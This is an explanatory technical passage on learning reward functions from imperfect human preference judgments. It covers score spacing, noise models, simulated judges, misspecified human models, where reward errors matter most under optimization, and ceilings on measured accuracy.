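Okabe and colleagues tested whether experts' disagreements with a formula were random. The attribute was the flatness of a material's electronic bands, meaning how little the electrons' energy changes with their momentum. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of band diagrams, and the majority judgment matched the formula's flatness score on 83% of the pairs with a clear result.

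If two experts depart from the formula independently, at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, they should disagree with each other at a rate of

$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

If two experts each depart from the formula on 20% of questions, and do so independently, they should disagree with each other on 32% of questions. Actual disagreement was lower than expected for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, so the experts tended to depart from the formula on the same questions.

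Differences in difficulty between pairs could produce this pattern without any shared criterion. If every expert guesses on 40% of the pairs and the rest are obvious, each departs from the formula on 20% of all pairs, but two experts disagree on only 20%. Okabe and colleagues acknowledge that the count of 44 isn't enough, and report that the gap is too large to come from independent errors, even after allowing for difficulty.

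They also estimate that about 5% of 3,504 training answers were reversed, while 21% of the answers collected with them disagreed with the formula. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because their model already allows for mistakes on close pairs through $P$ and the 5% covers only additional reversals.

The content of the disagreements is more convincing. The formula counts a band only if it stays close to a particular energy along at least half of the measured path. The component trained on the experts' answers also gave high scores to materials with shorter flat stretches. Whether the experts were wrong depends on what the designer means by "flat".

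### What an order leaves open

In the earlier laptop example, different scores with the same order led the robot to different paths. The spacing between scores also matters when a reward function adds two components. Suppose a robot's reward is the sum of a score for distance from a laptop and a score for steadiness of the cup. A person has ordered three distances as low, middle and top, and the designer scores low as 0 and top as 1. The robot chooses between the middle distance with a steadiness of 0.6 and the top distance with a steadiness of 0.

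| Score for the middle distance | Middle distance, steadiness 0.6 | Top distance, steadiness 0 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Middle distance |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Top distance |

Both scores for the middle distance fit the person's order perfectly. The choice changes when the score crosses 0.4, but correct answers about which distance is greater can't show which side of 0.4 the score belongs on, however many the person gives.

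Adjusting the weights can't fix this in general. Suppose the middle level of distance should score 0.5, so that each step in distance is worth 0.5 points of steadiness, but the component has learned 0.3. The step from low to middle then counts as 0.3, and the step from middle to top counts as 0.7. A gain of 0.6 in steadiness should outweigh the step from middle to top, which requires a weight on steadiness above 1.17. But a gain of 0.45 shouldn't outweigh the step from low to middle, which requires a weight below 0.67, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

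*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can order every pair correctly while its values are arbitrarily far off. This affects any method that adds components, including the weighted sum of human values that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use.

#### Spacing from noise

The Bradley–Terry model produces a definite spacing by assuming that all pairs are equally noisy. Suppose judges choose middle over low 80% of the time and top over middle just as often. The model puts both gaps at log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. After rescaling, the middle distance scores 0.5 and the robot chooses it.

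But perhaps judges pay half as much attention to the difference between middle and top. The 80% rate for that pair would then reflect a gap twice as large, 2.77. The middle distance would score 0.33, and the robot would choose the top distance instead. Both explanations predict the same 80% rates, so the designer would need to measure attention or noise separately to choose between them.

### What sets the spacing in a feature trace

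A feature trace contains no repeated answers from which to estimate noise. Bobu and colleagues label every earlier state in a trace as certain to have more of the attribute than every later one. For a pair with a learned gap of $g$, the training penalty is

$$\log(1 + e^{-g})$$

This always shrinks as $g$ grows, so no finite set of gaps is best when the traces never contradict each other, just as when a judge never makes a mistake. The extra term that ties the traces together doesn't limit the gap between their starts and ends. Bobu and colleagues rescale the finished component, which fixes its range, but the spacing of values within that range still depends on how the training went.

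The first training step shows where this spacing comes from. Suppose a trace has five states whose scores start out equal and can change freely. Every pair pushes its earlier state up and its later state down by the same amount. The first state is the earlier one in four pairs, so it gets four pushes up. The second gets three up and one down, and the middle state gets two of each. The net pushes are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 after rescaling. The score drops by the same amount from each recorded state to the next, however far the arm moved between them.

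If the robot records a state at regular time intervals, the spacing between states depends on the person's pace. The table shows two traces that start at the laptop and end 40 cm away.

| Movement | Recorded distances | Closeness score at 20 cm | Distance score at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast, then slow | 0, 20, 30, 35, 40 cm | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The distance score is 1 minus the closeness score. If 20 cm is the middle distance in the earlier example, the robot chooses it with the steady trace (1.1 against 1.0) but chooses the top distance with the other trace (0.85 against 1.0), even though both people kept perfectly to the order.

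As training continues, pairs that are already far apart stop contributing much, so for a while the gaps near the ends of a trace grow faster than those in the middle. A real network also has to fit many traces with one smooth function. If people move at different speeds in different traces, the effects of pace will partly cancel out, but not if everyone slows down at the same place. Contradictions between traces limit the gap between states. If nine traces out of ten put one state before another, the best gap for that pair alone is log 9, or about 2.2.

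Designers can remove the effect of pace by keeping only states spaced equally along the path. For distance from a laptop, this gives sensible spacing if the person moves straight outwards. It won't help much with an attribute that changes unevenly along the path, such as the danger of spilling. For that, the designer needs some judgments about how large the differences are.

### Training rewards on imperfect judges

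Researchers often test these problems with simulated judges because they then know the true reward. *B-Pref* used four simulated robot tasks and changed one feature of a perfect judge at a time. One judge reversed 10% of its answers, another followed the Bradley–Terry model, and a third gave more weight to the end of each clip. A fourth skipped pairs in which neither clip was good enough, and a fifth called close pairs equal.

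Two learning algorithms did fairly well when the judges' answers were correct, even if the judges skipped some pairs or called them equal, but often did poorly when answers could be wrong. On a hard walking task, the algorithms did better when judges skipped pairs or called them equal than when a perfect judge was forced to choose.

The sample-size arithmetic, by which reversing 10% of judgments requires only about 1.6 times as much data, does not apply directly here because it assumes a fixed set of items and a correct model of the noise. *B-Pref* allowed only 500 to 2,000 questions for the walking tasks, and its learners assumed Bradley–Terry noise, under which a mistake on an obvious pair is almost impossible, so such a mistake strongly influences training. A poor reward also changes what the robot does next, and therefore which clips the judge sees.

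*B-Pref* also tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, with marginal gains. Smoothing keeps any learned gap from growing far beyond log 19 (about 2.9), but a reversed answer still pushes the component the wrong way. Researchers still use these simulated judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, adapts them to yes-or-no feedback on single clips.

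#### When the model of the judge is wrong

A judge's errors may do less damage than a false assumption about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. Wrongly assuming that these people were noisily rational harmed the inference much more than the biases themselves did. For example, one simulated person planned only a few steps ahead and walked towards a nearby reward. A learning algorithm that assumed long-range planning inferred a low value for the larger, more distant reward.

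Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the learner's model of a person has to be. Their first theorem shows that, when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and the learner can still get their reward badly wrong. The proof constructs such a person by changing the behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

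Their second theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. If θ is the true reward parameter and $\hat\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. As the model of the person improves, this limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

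In simulations with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the assumed model of the player led to small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game, most of whom misjudged gravity, and trained a network to imitate them as a group. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The reward had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, so the test is weak evidence about a component with thousands of parameters.

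The theorem limits the size of the error but doesn't guarantee the correct order. In the length example, A's true lead over B is 0.5, and a model that ignores length infers a lead of −0.3. The squared error is 0.64. If all leads lie between −1 and 1, the theorem allows an error of up to about 1.3, so the bound holds even though the model puts the two texts in the wrong order.

#### Results with people

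Recent experiments with people are small but fairly encouraging. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated robot trajectories, and the researchers trained rewards on these ratings and, for comparison, on simulated ones. The simulated ratings led to only slightly better performance, even though participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. However, participants rated overall performance rather than a single attribute, and eight people are too few to show how often the method would fail.

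Okabe and colleagues trained a reward component on experts' judgments of a single attribute, flatness, and used it to guide a program that generates crystals. A rater who didn't know which crystals were guided preferred the guided one in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties. The guided crystal also had the better numerical score in 57% of comparisons. The rater was one of the researchers, so independent experts would provide a stronger test. Still, the component learned something useful from partly inconsistent judgments.

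Simulated judges can also compare a different quantity than people do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people's choices between clips follow regret (how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible) more closely than the total reward in each clip, so its simulated judges compare regret. A similar mismatch could affect judgments of a single attribute. A judge asked which path is closer to a laptop may compare the nearest points of the two paths, while the training adds up closeness over every state. The judge could then choose a path that briefly passes right next to the laptop, even though the other path has the higher total closeness.

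### Errors where the optimizer searches

Ordering accuracy, the share of pairs that a component puts in the right order, counts every pair equally. But an optimizer searches for the items with the highest reward, so mistakes among those items matter far more than mistakes elsewhere.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a chatbot trained to raise its reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. They assume that the true quality of the original answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learned reward only rearranges these values. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer whose learned score is $u$. The average true quality after training is then

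$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Here β is the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The exponential makes the answers with the highest learned scores dominate the result. The table shows the results of applying the formula to four learned rewards.

| Learned reward | Pairs in the right order | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.005 |
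|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100% | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Worst 10% in reverse order | 99% | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 99% | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| Worst 90% in reverse order | 19% | 0.642 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

Reversing the order within the best or the worst 10% of answers misorders 1% of pairs. When the worst 10% are reversed, the result is as good as with a perfect reward. When the best 10% are reversed, stronger optimization first improves the answers and then makes them worse. The reward that orders only 19% of pairs correctly does badly under weak optimization, but under strong optimization it does better than the reward with the best 10% reversed.

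Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to be accurate mainly among the best answers. Their calculations suggest that ordering the top 10% correctly is enough for near-optimal results when optimization is moderate. Real errors are less regular than the ones in these calculations, because two answers of the same quality can get different scores if one contains an apology.

They also tested the idea with written scoring criteria, which a language model refined by looking at pairs of answers. Comparing two great answers improved the criteria more than comparing two good ones. On medical questions, the chatbot resulting from the great pair beat a reference model 26.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the good pair. With four diverse great pairs, the rate rose to 34.4%, but diversity explains only part of that rise because this version also used more pairs. The same language model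 wrote the criteria and judged the results, so it is unclear whether people would see the same improvement.

For harmfulness, where the weight is negative, the optimizer searches among the least harmful texts. A designer might spend most of the annotation budget on clearly dangerous texts and still leave errors in the region being searched. When the reward is a sum of several components, the search may settle in the middle of one component's scale because texts there earn more reward from another component. The designer can find out which region matters by running some optimization and asking judges to compare the outputs.

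Yes-or-no judgments have the same problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses systems that generate many answers and keep one that the reward model accepts. Suppose 10% of answers are acceptable, and two reward models are both 95% accurate. One accepts 5% of the bad answers and rejects 5% of the good ones. The other accepts 2% of the bad answers and rejects 32% of the good ones. With many answers to choose from, the first picks a good answer 68% of the time and the second 79%. Accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because other good answers usually remain.

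*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops measures of accuracy that give more weight to harmful misorderings. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could be weak. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that no bound based only on pairwise error can guarantee good results when a system picks the best of many answers.

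### Why measured accuracy has a ceiling

Designers usually measure a component's accuracy against human answers, and some of those answers are wrong. Suppose the component orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, and judges reverse a share ε of the test answers at random. The component matches an answer if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

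When judges reverse 20% of pairs, a perfect component matches their labels on only 80% of pairs, and a component that is right 90% of the time matches them on 74%. By the same formula, two judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs. So the component that matches the judges 74% of the time agrees with them more often than they agree with each other, and is right more often than any of them.

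A component can be more accurate than the judges who trained it because it combines thousands of their answers. If one judge misreads a text, the component still learns from other judges and from similar texts, so independent mistakes largely cancel out.

The agreement between judges gives only a range for the ceiling because, as with repeat rates, the result depends on how much difficulty varies between pairs. At 68% agreement, the ceiling is 80% if all pairs are equally hard, but only 68% if judges agree completely on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. For an agreement rate of $A$, the ceiling lies between $A$ and

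$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

so a component with 72% measured accuracy could be well short of the best possible result, or the apparent ceiling could be an underestimate because the test pairs differ from those used to measure agreement. Several answers to each test pair would show how difficulty varies.

If judges share a bias, the ceiling disappears and the test becomes misleading. Suppose they all wrongly choose the longer text as more harmful on the same 20% of pairs and are right about the rest. A component that has learned to reward length can match all of their answers while ordering only 80% of pairs correctly. A component that orders every pair correctly scores 80%, so a designer who picks the higher score will discard it. To avoid this, the test set should include pairs of equal length, or pairs in which the shorter text is known to be more harmful.
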